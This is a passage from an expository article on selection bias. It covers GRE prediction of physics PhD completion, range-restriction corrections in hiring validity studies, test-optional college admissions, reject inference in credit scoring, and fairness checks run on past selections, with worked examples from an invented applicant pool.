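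*Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (Weissman, 2019) criticized it on several grounds, the most important being that controlling for program tier hides some of the test's predictive power. GRE scores affect which program admits a student, but so do research experience, letters and other strengths that were not in the data, which makes tier a collider in the language of causal graphs. Among students in the same tier, those with low scores will tend to have more of these other strengths, just as the low scorers in the example above all had strong letters.

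Weissman also objected to treating a result that misses statistical significance as evidence of no effect. For the 402 US women in the data, for example, the Quantitative score had a coefficient of 0.017 per percentile point, with a standard error of 0.012. This is not significant, but it is larger than the significant coefficient of 0.010 for all US students. There were too few women in the data to tell whether the test works less well for them.

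The Physics and Quantitative scores also overlap, with a correlation of 0.55 in the full sample, so a model containing both divides their shared effect between them and estimates each one less precisely. If we add the separate gaps that Miller and colleagues reported, a US student at the 90th percentile on both tests would be roughly 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to finish than one at the 10th percentile on both. This is a moderate effect, and many high scorers would still leave without a degree.

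In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) reported a model without the tiers. The coefficient on the Physics test was 0.0058 with a standard error of 0.0031 (P = 0.06), close to the 0.005 they had published, and they concluded that collider bias was minimal. The new model measures each student's score against their program's average and lets completion rates differ between programs. This check is weaker than it sounds because it still compares students admitted by the same program, and selection on several merits distorts comparisons among them.

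The estimate is also too imprecise to rule much out. With a coefficient of 0.0058 per percentile point, the odds of finishing are 1.34 times as high for a student 50 points higher, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to about 1.8.

The reply concedes that the confidence intervals in the original figure were about three times too wide, because the calculation had ignored correlations among the errors, and that the Quantitative scores were restricted in range. Miller and colleagues say the middle half of their sample was spread about two-thirds as widely as that of all physics test takers, but their own table gives 10 percentile points against 22, which is less than half. Range restriction does not bias the coefficients in this kind of model, but it makes them less precise and so less likely to reach significance. On the Physics test, the sample was nearly as spread out as the test takers,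 at 43 points against 49. But that comparison pools programs ranked from 5th to 105th, and the spread within any one of them could be much narrower.

They held their position on overlap between the tests, which was mild by the usual statistical measure. They also compared models on a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra variables. For US women, undergraduate grades alone did best. For all students, the published model with the GRE scores beat grades alone by 7.6 points, and the reply counts a gap of six or more as substantial. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the scores fail to predict completion.

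Highly ranked programs admit high scorers and may also support their students better, so an analysis that ignored which program a student attended could attribute the effect of that support to the test. Miller and colleagues said in 2019 that they could not tell whether students at highly ranked programs finished more often because of selection, resources or their own drive. In a letter to Physics Today, *The usefulness of GRE scores*, Small concluded that the study does not show that the GRE lacks predictive power. That seems right, but the study does show that the scores leave most of the variation in who finishes unexplained, which is nearly enough to make the case against strict cut-offs.

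### When the correction goes too far

Personnel psychologists face the same difficulty with employees, and for decades they dealt with it by adjusting their validity estimates upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that these corrections were too large, including in their own earlier work.

The validity of a selection method is its correlation with later job performance. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test people already in the job, so they don't know how widely the original applicants' scores were spread. Meta-analysts, who pool many studies, took the spread ratio U from the predictive studies that reported it and applied it to all the studies, about 80% of which were concurrent.

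U, the ratio of the spread of test scores among applicants to the spread among hires, can differ a lot depending on how people were hired. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread among hires is 0.60 of the spread among applicants, and U is 1.67. Employees in a concurrent study were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview. Even if that method correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread among hires stays at 0.90 or more of the spread among applicants, so U is at most 1.11, unless the employer hired only a very small share of applicants. The Case II correction raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 when U is 1.67, but only to 0.28 when U is 1.11.

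The order of stages matters for the same reason. When an employer screens on an ability test and interviews only those who pass, the screening restricts the range of test scores directly and the range of interview grades only indirectly, so the two need different corrections.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its estimates with the standard ones, which Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Both sets of estimates are also corrected for unreliable performance ratings.

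| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored against performance data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data rather than the corrections. Validities also vary widely around their averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, so a badly designed interview may predict very little.

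The revision changes the tradeoff between predicting well and selecting similar shares of each group. Black and white Americans' average scores differ by 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and by 0.23 in structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods and then removed the ability test. Removing it lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. An employer could therefore drop the test that separates the groups most and lose relatively little validity.

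Oh and colleagues dispute the premise. They cite large reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found about the same observed validities, which suggests similar range restriction in both. They also report that the spread of ability scores among employees averages about 0.70 times that among applicants, compared with about 0.90 for personality measures. Correcting for a ratio of 0.70 raises an observed validity of 0.25 to 0.35, roughly midway between the two figures above. When an employer has no applicant data, Oh and colleagues would start from the spread among applicants nationally and reduce it somewhat, rather than assume no restriction.

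Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favour correcting whenever the applicant data exist. Most studies in the meta-analyses do not report how the employees were originally hired, and Sackett and colleagues think leaving those studies uncorrected understates validity only modestly. The disagreement is therefore about how people in these older studies were hired.

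Later evidence partly favours the lower estimates, at least for current hiring. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 validity coefficients for ability tests from four periods. They found that applicants for a given occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education and to employers asking for degrees. Using national norms to estimate the spread of ability among applicants therefore overcorrects for range restriction, and the right correction is now minimal in about three-quarters of cases. Schools and universities have thus already selected among the applicants for such jobs before the employer sees them. A low correlation in that pool may be correct for the employer's purposes but a poor guide to ability in the wider population.

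### When applicants choose what is missing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, most US colleges stopped requiring scores on the SAT or ACT, the two main admissions tests. Under these test-optional policies, applicants know their scores when they decide whether to send them. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023), which covers applications to 50 major colleges for entry in 2021, found that applicants withheld low scores and sent high ones. They also considered their other academic credentials and how selective the college was.

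The scores are therefore missing not at random. Submitted scores are bunched towards the top, which restricts their range. Students admitted without submitting one presumably had other strengths, so both distortions return. A college can fill part of the gap by asking students for their scores after they enrol, but it can't require them from applicants it rejected.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reports that, after the university went test-optional in June 2020, students who had not submitted scores earned lower first-term grades. The paper mainly examines whether scores became less predictive of grades once students had ChatGPT, and one of its checks includes only students who entered in fall 2020 or earlier, when scores were still compulsory. The university had grades for enrolled students with and without scores, but not for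 applicants it had rejected. The comparison shows that missing scores carry information about later grades, but it does not show whether the university was wrong to admit the students who withheld them.

The best-known evidence against test-optional admissions comes from Dartmouth College. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) build on a memo they wrote for the college with Elizabeth Cascio. Their data come from two admission cycles that required test scores and two that didn't, and cover more than 99,000 applicants, according to Score At The Top's *How Test-Optional Policies Harm High-Achieving Disadvantaged Students*.

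They find that high-achieving applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds withheld their scores too often. These applicants had a 2.9% chance of admission without a score and 10.2% with one. For high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college, sending a score multiplied the chance of admission by 2.4. Their explanation is that elite colleges consider an applicant's circumstances when judging a score, so one below the college average can still help. Deming (2024) notes in *The Worst Way to Do College Admissions* that Dartmouth students averaged about 1480 out of 1600 on the SAT, and applicants below that mark were much less likely to submit their scores. Deming's broader objection is that optional tests make applying more complicated, which hurts people with less guidance.

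This result is about admission decisions, which Dartmouth has for every applicant, so no outcomes are missing. How much of the gap would close if more people sent their scores depends on how similar the two sets of applicants were in other ways.

The claim that scores predict performance can be tested only on enrolled students, because only they have college grades. Sacerdote and colleagues find that scores predict first-year grades equally well across income groups and that school grades and class rank add little. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) extends this to several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Students with a perfect score earned first-year averages 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students with 1200 on the SAT or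 25 on the ACT. Students with a perfect 4.0 from school earned averages less than 0.1 points higher than those with 3.2, according to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation. On a common scale, the slope for test scores was four times that for school grades.

Both slopes come from students these colleges had already admitted. A student admitted with a 3.2 GPA or a 1200 SAT probably had something remarkable elsewhere in the application. Selection on several merits can therefore flatten both slopes, and it has a larger effect on the slope for whichever credential the committee was more willing to trade against other strengths. The factor of four is therefore good evidence about enrolled students, but it could be too high or too low for the applicant pool.

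Research on a less selected population reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2024), Elaine Allensworth said that a 2020 University of Chicago study found that school grades predicted college graduation more strongly and consistently than ACT scores did. That study followed a general population of high school students, not one that colleges had already selected. It also measured a different outcome, since graduation may depend more on persistence than first-year exam results do. The two findings can both be true, but neither can be reliably applied to the other's setting.

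Outcomes such as later earnings can be measured for rejected applicants as well as admitted ones, which avoids part of the problem. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Who gets into the best colleges and why?*, 2025) compared people who were admitted from college waiting lists with others who were not, and followed both into work. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public one raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. They also report that test scores are highly predictive of success after college, while the factors that favour applicants from rich families are not. Waitlisted applicants are close to the admission line, so the comparison does not cover people the colleges would never have considered.

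The evidence on who gets in is less favourable to compulsory tests. *Test-Optional College Admissions* uses data from the largest US application platform for 2018 to 2021. Underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates after tests became optional. However, those colleges enrolled more students with lower test scores but high grades from school, especially first-generation and lower-income students. Bennett compared institutions that adopted such policies earlier and also found increases in low-income students, underrepresented minorities and women. These studies cover applications or enrolment, not how the additional students fared.

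These findings are compatible with the Dartmouth paper, because a test-optional policy can help a disadvantaged applicant with a low score and excellent grades while hurting one who mistakenly withholds a fairly good score. The EduLedger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges* reports that first-generation applicants were less likely to submit scores at almost every level of school grades. Requiring scores from everyone prevents that mistake but also removes the protection for low scorers.

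MIT, Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth have gone back to requiring tests. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes another selective university that tried to make up for the missing scores with software. For the 2021–22 cycle, the university trained algorithms on its past admissions data to give officers a signal that did not depend on tests and to keep them from overlooking strong applicants. Officers still made every decision, using essays, letters and other material the model did not have. Such a signal is weakest for types of applicant the university had seldom admitted, because they overlap little with the applicants it did admit.

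## Lending: the unknown repayment of refused applicants

A lender's credit model must score every applicant, but the lender can fit it only to people who received loans. The model learns from fairly safe borrowers and then scores a wider, riskier set of applicants.

The credit industry tries to correct this through reject inference, which uses what lenders know about refused applicants, usually their application forms and credit histories. Analysts have long disagreed about whether it works. According to the conference abstract *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains.

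### Approved applicants who never borrow

Lenders also lack repayment records for approved applicants who turn the loan down. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, therefore divide applicants by whether they got a loan rather than by whether the lender approved them. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied an online US lending platform where only 14.7% of approved applicants in 2021–2023 took the loan.

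The two gaps probably bias the records in opposite directions. Lenders refuse people who look risky, whereas lower-risk applicants often walk away or look for better terms, according to Coots and colleagues. A method that assumes everyone without a loan is a worse risk than the borrowers will therefore misjudge many who declined an offer.

### Extrapolation and reweighting

Group A of the invented pool can represent a lender's applicants. The application form replaces the résumé, a document check replaces the interview, and repayment replaces job success. Borrowers repaid 1,728 of the 2,460 loans (70.2%), whereas only 52.4% of all applicants would have repaid.

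In extrapolation, the lender fits a model to its borrowers, predicts how refused applicants would have repaid, adds those predictions to the data as if they were outcomes, and fits the model again. This assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with the same recorded features, which is true in the invented pool. Half of the 360 borrowers with strong forms and poor document checks repaid, and the lender refused another 1,080 such applicants after the check. If the lender counts each refused applicant as half a repaid loan and half a default, the repayment rate for all 1,440 is still 50%.

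This version is called fuzzy augmentation. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that with logistic regression, the standard credit-scoring model, the second fit always gives the same model as the first, whatever the reason for the missing outcomes.

Another version rounds each prediction to "repaid" or "default", which makes the model worse. Of the 210 borrowers with weak forms and poor checks, 63 (30%) repaid. The lender refused another 630 such applicants after the check. If it labels all 630 as defaults, the group's repayment rate falls to 63 out of 840, or 7.5%. For applicants with strong forms and good checks, rounding raises the rate from 80% to 85%. The predictions look much more certain, although the lender has no new information. More data does not remove this bias. In real portfolios with few defaults, rounding can also label nearly every refused applicant as "repaid".

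Reweighting, here by inverse probability weighting, counts each borrower more heavily the less likely the lender was to approve such a person. It leaves the refused applicants' outcomes blank. In group A, applicants with a strong form and a good check had a 67.5% chance of a loan, so each borrower of this kind counts as about 1.5 applicants. Those with a weak form and a poor check had a 5% chance, so each such borrower counts as 20. With these weights, the 1,728 repaid loans count as 5,240 applicants, the true number who would have repaid.

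The method requires overlap and outcomes that are missing at random. Overlap often fails, and Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example of jobless people, who never get loans. Even when both conditions hold, the weights do not improve a credit model that can already fit the true relationship, because they do not change the repayment rate for any one kind of applicant. They can help when the model is too simple, such as when it fits a straight line to a relationship that curves among riskier applicants.

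### Score bands and the Heckman model

Parcelling allows for the possibility that refused applicants are worse risks than their files suggest. The lender sorts applicants into bands, often ten, by predicted repayment. Within each band, it multiplies the borrowers' default rate by a "prudence factor" to get the rate for refused applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe 1.15 as a common in-house choice. With that factor, if 70% of a band's borrowers defaulted, the lender would assign the refused applicants in it a default rate of 80.5%.

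The factor is meant to account for good reasons that staff had for refusing these people but did not record. But the lender cannot estimate the factor from its data or test it. If the staff used only recorded information, as in the invented pool, any factor above one makes the predictions worse. With a factor of exactly one, the method is the same as extrapolation.

The Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, tries to estimate the effect of the unrecorded reasons. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, set it out as two equations:

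- Default: d\* = f₁(X₁) + ε₁, and the person defaults if d\* is zero or more.
- Acceptance: a\* = f₂(X₂) + ε₂, and the lender approves the loan if a\* is zero or more.

X₁ and X₂ are the recorded characteristics in each equation, and the error terms ε₁ and ε₂ cover everything else. If loan officers can spot unrecorded signs of reliability, people with a high ε₂ will tend to have a low ε₁. Fitting both equations together gives an estimate of the correlation between the error terms, which is used to adjust the default equation. Because default is a yes-or-no outcome, Banasik and Crook use a variant called a bivariate probit.

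The bivariate probit assumes that the errors follow a joint normal distribution. It also needs a characteristic that affects acceptance but not default. Without one, the estimated correlation between the errors depends mostly on the assumed distribution. The method adds nothing if the errors are uncorrelated.

The Heckman model can also fail when a correction is needed. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with a court judgment for debt, follows its rule exactly, and then builds a new model that leaves judgments out. The outcomes are missing not at random, but the acceptance rule has no unexplained part, so the Heckman model cannot estimate a correction.

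### Tests with known outcomes

Banasik and Crook had unusual data from a lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone to learn how they would repay. The sample covered 12,208 applicants, and the lender had recorded which of them it would normally have accepted, about two-thirds of the total. A model built on only those applicants predicted repayment for the whole sample as well as a model built on everyone, so there was no room for reject inference to improve the predictions.

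To create a harder test, they invented stricter acceptance rules. They fitted a scoring rule to the Scottish applicants, used it to rank the English and Welsh ones, and trained models on only the top fifth. The table shows how those models performed on 3,222 held-out applicants of all kinds. The ranking score is the chance that a model places a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

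| Training data | Correction | Correctly classified | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth, logistic model | None | 70.2% | 0.782 |
| Top fifth, logistic model | Reweighting | 69.2% | 0.736 |
| Top fifth, probit model | None | 70.1% | 0.784 |
| Top fifth, probit model | Heckman type | 69.8% | 0.784 |
| Everyone, logistic model | None | 73.7% | 0.805 |

Accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points lower without the refused applicants, and neither correction recovered any of the loss. Reweighting did badly because a few unusual borrowers had to represent nearly everyone the lender refused. At the bottom of the acceptance scale, 37 accepted applicants represented 4,641 people, or about 125 each. In the Heckman model, the errors had almost no correlation.

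Most of the loss came from a badly placed cut-off. If the lender had known what share of all applicants would repay, it could have raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6% just by moving the cut-off, without knowing which refused applicants would repay.

Ehrhardt and colleagues ran a related test on three loan portfolios from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, one with about 200,000 files and two with about 30,000 each. They pretended that the lender had used a stricter cut-off, hid the outcomes of borrowers below it, and tried each method. None consistently beat ignoring the refused applicants. The lender had approved all of these people, so the test does not show how well the methods work on applicants it really refused.

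Some results are more favourable. In the synthetic data of *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), training on a biased sample lowered the ranking score by 0.059, and the paper's own method recovered about 36% of the loss. Lenders can also look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia examined this practice in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. They found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy. Repayment to other lenders is information that the four methods above lack, but it covers only refused applicants who found credit elsewhere, perhaps on different terms.

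### A German bank and a weak shadow variable

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a set of German bank records that he and two colleagues had studied in 2013. The bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. It decided using a scorecard, a formula that adds up points for 13 characteristics of each applicant.

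The 2013 analysis allowed for acceptance to depend on future repayment even among people with the same characteristics. It corrected for this with a shadow variable, which the lender records for every applicant. A shadow variable must predict repayment but be unrelated to acceptance among people with the same repayment outcome and other characteristics.

Work experience was a shadow variable in the earlier example of people who withhold their income. It let us calculate the share of high earners because it was much more common among them (80%) than among low earners (30%). A lender can use the same calculation to find p, the share of all applicants who would repay.

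Suppose, however, that 51% of borrowers who repaid and 49% of those who defaulted had lived at the same address for years, compared with 50% of all applicants. Then 0.51p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 50%. But if sampling error moved the figure for all applicants by one percentage point, p would become 0% or 100%. With shares as far apart as in the income example, the same error would move p by only two points. A weak shadow variable identifies the correction in theory, but a sample of ordinary size provides almost no information about it. If the two shares were equal, even unlimited data would not identify it.

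The 2013 analysis used months at the current address because that characteristic was least connected with acceptance, but nobody checked whether it predicted repayment. Bücker finds that it hardly does, with a test statistic of 0.33 when he looks for at least 10. The original estimate implied that good payers' odds of acceptance were 939 times those of otherwise similar bad payers. Bücker's 95% range for this ratio runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he says he has not established how reliable that range is.

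Accepted and refused applicants also overlap very little. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of the 3,872 new ones, or about 250 people. If they defaulted at the average rate, the data would include only about 11 defaults by new customers. After weighting by the 2013 model, the 9,780 applications carry about as much information as 154 equally weighted records.

### Is the missingness nonignorable "by construction"?

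Bücker writes that the missingness in these data is nonignorable (missing not at random) "by construction", because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. This conclusion does not follow if all 13 inputs are on file and nothing else influenced the decision.

In that case the bank's judgement is calculated from the 13 characteristics, so the outcomes are missing at random, as in the invented pool. Ehrhardt and colleagues say this holds whenever selection applies a cut-off to a score and all the score's inputs are recorded. Banasik and Crook say it also holds for a lender that follows its rule exactly, provided the new model leaves out no relevant input.

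Bücker later uses this assumption to explain why he could find no good shadow variable. He considers a scorecard built to predict default as well as possible, and assumes that any remaining variation in decisions is unrelated to repayment. Such a scorecard uses every characteristic that helps it predict default, and a characteristic it uses cannot be a shadow variable. The proof is sound, but under its assumptions acceptance does not depend on repayment once the characteristics are fixed, so the lender would not need a shadow variable.

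Something other than the 13 characteristics in Bücker's acceptance model may well have influenced the bank's decisions. The fitted model gives at least one accepted applicant only a 0.33% chance of acceptance. If the bank had decided every case by a fixed cut-off on those characteristics, and the model had coded them as the scorecard did, the model could have separated accepted from refused applicants perfectly. Perhaps staff overrode some scores, the cut-off moved, or the scorecard combined characteristics in a way the model did not capture. The data would be missing not at random only if the decisions depended on something related to repayment and absent from the file. That is plausible, but it depends on how the bank's staff worked, which the records do not show.

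Bücker also asks how much of the scorecard would hold under a limited departure from missing at random. For the 5,908 existing customers, he allows good payers to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad payers with the same recorded characteristics. Of the nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among accepted customers, only the one for the worst credit bureau class keeps a clear sign once he also allows for sampling error. This is more useful to the bank than a single corrected scorecard because it shows which conclusions depend on unrecorded reasons for acceptance.

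He also looked for a shadow variable in a larger dataset from the US platform Lending Club, with 1,839,397 applications in 2014 and 223,102 funded loans. None of the six characteristics qualified. Lending Club required a minimum credit score, and 66% of declined applications, about a million, fell below the lowest funded score. The platform had no comparable borrowers for those applications.

### Retraining on past approvals

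Lenders rebuild their models regularly, so the borrowers one model approves become the training data for the next. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that retrained its model this way without reject inference. Accuracy fell slightly over time, while precision and recall improved. Recall is the share of a class, such as defaulters, that a model correctly identifies.

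*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) added reject inference to such a cycle. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) describes the design. The simulated bank starts with a random sample of customers. In each of ten rounds, it receives new applicants, approves those the model expects to repay, and retrains the model. The study compared five kinds of reject inference with a bank that trained only on its borrowers and an "oracle" that learned everyone's true outcome.

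In a dataset of customers in Taiwan, 22.0% of the whole population defaulted. After ten rounds, the training data contained too few defaulters (17.1%) when the bank used only its borrowers, and too many (26.8%) when it used simple extrapolation.

Simple extrapolation was nevertheless the most accurate of the seven strategies in every combination of dataset and model, and the oracle was less accurate than the bank that trained only on borrowers. Scarone attributes the oracle's result to the greater variety of real outcomes, which makes the prediction task harder. That suggests the strategies were not all tested on the same task. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that accuracy on refused applicants is misleading when a model has supplied their outcomes.

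Bücker summarizes the 2026 paper as showing that accuracy can rise while recall collapses, but Scarone says simple extrapolation also had the highest recall. They may be referring to different strategies, or one may mean recall for defaulters and the other recall for people who repay. Accuracy and recall can diverge in data like these. If 22% default, a model that approves everyone is right 78% of the time but identifies no defaulters.

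The share of defaulters in the training data is not a reliable guide either, because a lender can add a realistic number of predicted defaults without learning who would actually default. Fuzzy augmentation and a related method, Twins, kept the share close to 22%, which Scarone counts in their favour. But Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, both methods give exactly the same model as ignoring the refused applicants. The proof may not fully apply to Scarone and Baeza-Yates's models, which were based on decision trees.

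A more direct measure, Kickout, subtracts the share of refused applicants who would have repaid from the share who would have defaulted. If 60% would have defaulted, Kickout equals 0.2. A new labelling method in *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* (2026) beat established ones on a related measure, but its ranking score was only competitive. Calculating Kickout requires the true outcomes of refused applicants, which a lender can get only by lending to some of them. In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's simulations, approving 2–5% of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was.

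### An audit of a fintech lender

Coots and colleagues had two separate sets of records from their lending platform, which approves and prices personal loans automatically. One covers 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, with monthly repayments. The other covers 125,345 applications from 2021–2023 and records whether the lender approved each one, on what terms, and whether the applicant took the loan. The researchers also had all the risk variables that the lender used, but not its risk score.

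The lender did not ask applicants for their race or gender. The platform estimated the probability of each race from surname and location, and gender from first name. The researchers used these probabilities as weights, so a borrower with a 60% chance of being white counted as 0.6 of a white borrower.

| Group | Default rate, 2019 loans | Approved applicants who took the loan, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
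| White | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| Black | 13.4% | 16.4% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 18.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 14.5% |
| Women | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| Men | 11.8% | 13.8% |

Even if a lender lends to everyone below the same risk limit, a group with more people just under the limit will default more often. A higher default rate therefore does not show that the lender favoured that group, so Coots and colleagues compared annual returns. If a lender prices risk correctly and does not charge extra for bearing it, loans to every group should earn about the same.

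Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3–8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this test, the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively cheap loans for their risk. The gaps are harder to explain because the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and men were above average.

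The researchers then built their own risk model from the lender's variables, without race or gender. It underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. US fair-lending law forbids using such a model, but they estimate that it would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women.

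The evidence is strongest for the loans the platform made. The researchers say their test covers pricing and would miss a lender that refused minority applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly. Their estimates of how approvals would change also come from models trained on funded borrowers.

Automated approval removed the bias that comes from loan officers acting on unrecorded impressions, but applicants still chose whether to accept. If Black applicants who accepted were riskier than those with similar files who declined, the model would underestimate risk among Black borrowers even if it was right about Black applicants as a whole. Coots and colleagues tested whether applicants comparing lenders explained the gaps in returns, by predicting what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted. The gaps remained, but the prediction was based on people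 who did accept, so it cannot fully rule out unrecorded differences between them and those who declined.

### Thin credit files

Some applicants have short credit histories with few accounts, which lenders call thin files. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because these groups' credit reports contain less useful information. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

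Imprecise scores can create gaps in approval rates between groups that are equally likely to repay. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance. A lender with detailed files on the first group sorts its applicants correctly 90% of the time, so those marked safe have an 87% chance of repaying. The lender has only thin files on the second group and sorts its applicants correctly 60% of the time, so those marked safe have a 78% chance. If the lender needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to break even, it will approve half the first group and nobody in the second.

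A more generous lender would produce the opposite gap. Applicants marked risky have a 63% chance of repaying in the first group and 72% in the second. If the lender required at least a 70% chance, it would still approve half the first group but everyone in the second. Thin files therefore hurt good applicants most when lending is strict and help risky applicants when it is generous.

Reject inference cannot supply the information missing from a thin credit file. Even if the lender learned how every refused applicant would have repaid, it still could not use a thin file to tell safe applicants from risky ones. It would need better early information, such as rent payments or bank records. Refusal can also keep a file thin, because someone who cannot borrow does not build up a record of repaying.

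Coots and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and another in which they overestimated risk for women in subprime lending. A lender could correct these errors in group averages by adding group membership to the model, if the law allowed it. Thin files cause a different kind of error, because they make it harder to rank people within a group. In the fintech audit, adding race and gender corrected the averages but raised the model's ranking score only from 0.665 to 0.667.

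## Why a fairness check on past selections can mislead

Employers and lenders often try out a new selection rule on past records to see whether it treats groups alike. If the test is for equal opportunity, it compares how often the rule selects able people (those who would turn out well) from each group. Only past hires or borrowers have known outcomes, so only they can be in the test. Developers of fairness software go further and adjust the rule until the groups' rates match on these records. The argument against trusting the result runs as follows:

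1. The developer adjusts a rule until it selects able people from each group at the same rate, measured among past hires.
2. Able people who were hired differ from able people who applied, because the employer chose them partly on features that the new rule also uses.
3. This difference can be larger in one group than in another.
4. Equal rates among past hires therefore need not mean equal rates among applicants.

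To see the size of the error, let S = 1 if the new rule selects a person, and let D = 1 if the employer hired that person in the past. Y is the outcome and G the group, as before. Then

P(S = 1 | Y = 1, G, D = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, G) × P(D = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1, G) / P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G).

The left side is the rate measured on past hires, and the first term on the right is the true rate among applicants. The fraction at the end is the distortion, which is above one when the new rule favours the same sort of able people as the old process did.

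### The check in the invented pool

Suppose the invented employer considers a rule that selects everyone with a strong résumé and nobody else.

| Share the rule selects | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of able applicants | 51.9% | 28.8% | 23.1 |
| Of able people among past hires | 85.4% | 68.7% | 16.7 |
| Of all applicants | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 |
| Of all past hires | 80.5% | 60.7% | 19.8 |

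The true gap in equal opportunity is 23 points, but the employer would measure 17 from its past hires. It had hired 54.3% of the able applicants with strong résumés in both groups, but 33.0% of all able applicants in A and 22.8% in B. The measured rate is therefore 1.65 times the true rate in A and 2.38 times the true rate in B, so the rule looks better than it is for both groups and the gap between them looks smaller.

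In other applicant pools, the check overstates the gap instead. If only 10% of résumés in A and 5% in B were strong, and nothing else changed, the rule would select 15.2% of able applicants in A and 7.9% in B. Measured on past hires, those rates would be 49.4% and 31.6%, so the employer would see a gap of 18 points when the true gap was 7.

Adjusting the rule until the gap among able past hires disappears does not equalize selection rates among able applicants. In the original pool, the employer could close the measured gap by selecting only a random 80% of A's strong résumés. The rule would then select 68.7% of able past hires in each group, but 41.8% of able applicants in A and 28.8% in B. The employer could instead select every strong résumé and a random 53% of B's weak ones. The rule would then select 85.4% of able past hires in each group, but 51.9% of able applicants in A and 66.8%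 in B.

Both rules pass the same check, but one leaves group B 13 points behind and the other puts it 15 points ahead. The second overshoots because people with weak résumés make up 31% of B's successful hires but 71% of its able applicants. Adding 32% of B's applicants with weak résumés would have been enough to close the gap.

Goel and colleagues' general result, Proposition 1, is that naive estimates of a rule's error rates for each group, made from people selected in the past, do not converge on the true rates however many records there are. This holds even when software made the past decisions from recorded features, so P(Y | X) can be recovered. The estimates fail because the features X influence both the past decision and the new rule's prediction, and the two remain linked even among people with the same outcome and group. Goel and colleagues call the result unsurprising but say that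 designers of fairness algorithms often ignore it.

A better model does not solve the problem. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), the best possible model for the selected people can also be the best for everyone, but its average performance will generally differ between the two populations.

### Residual unfairness

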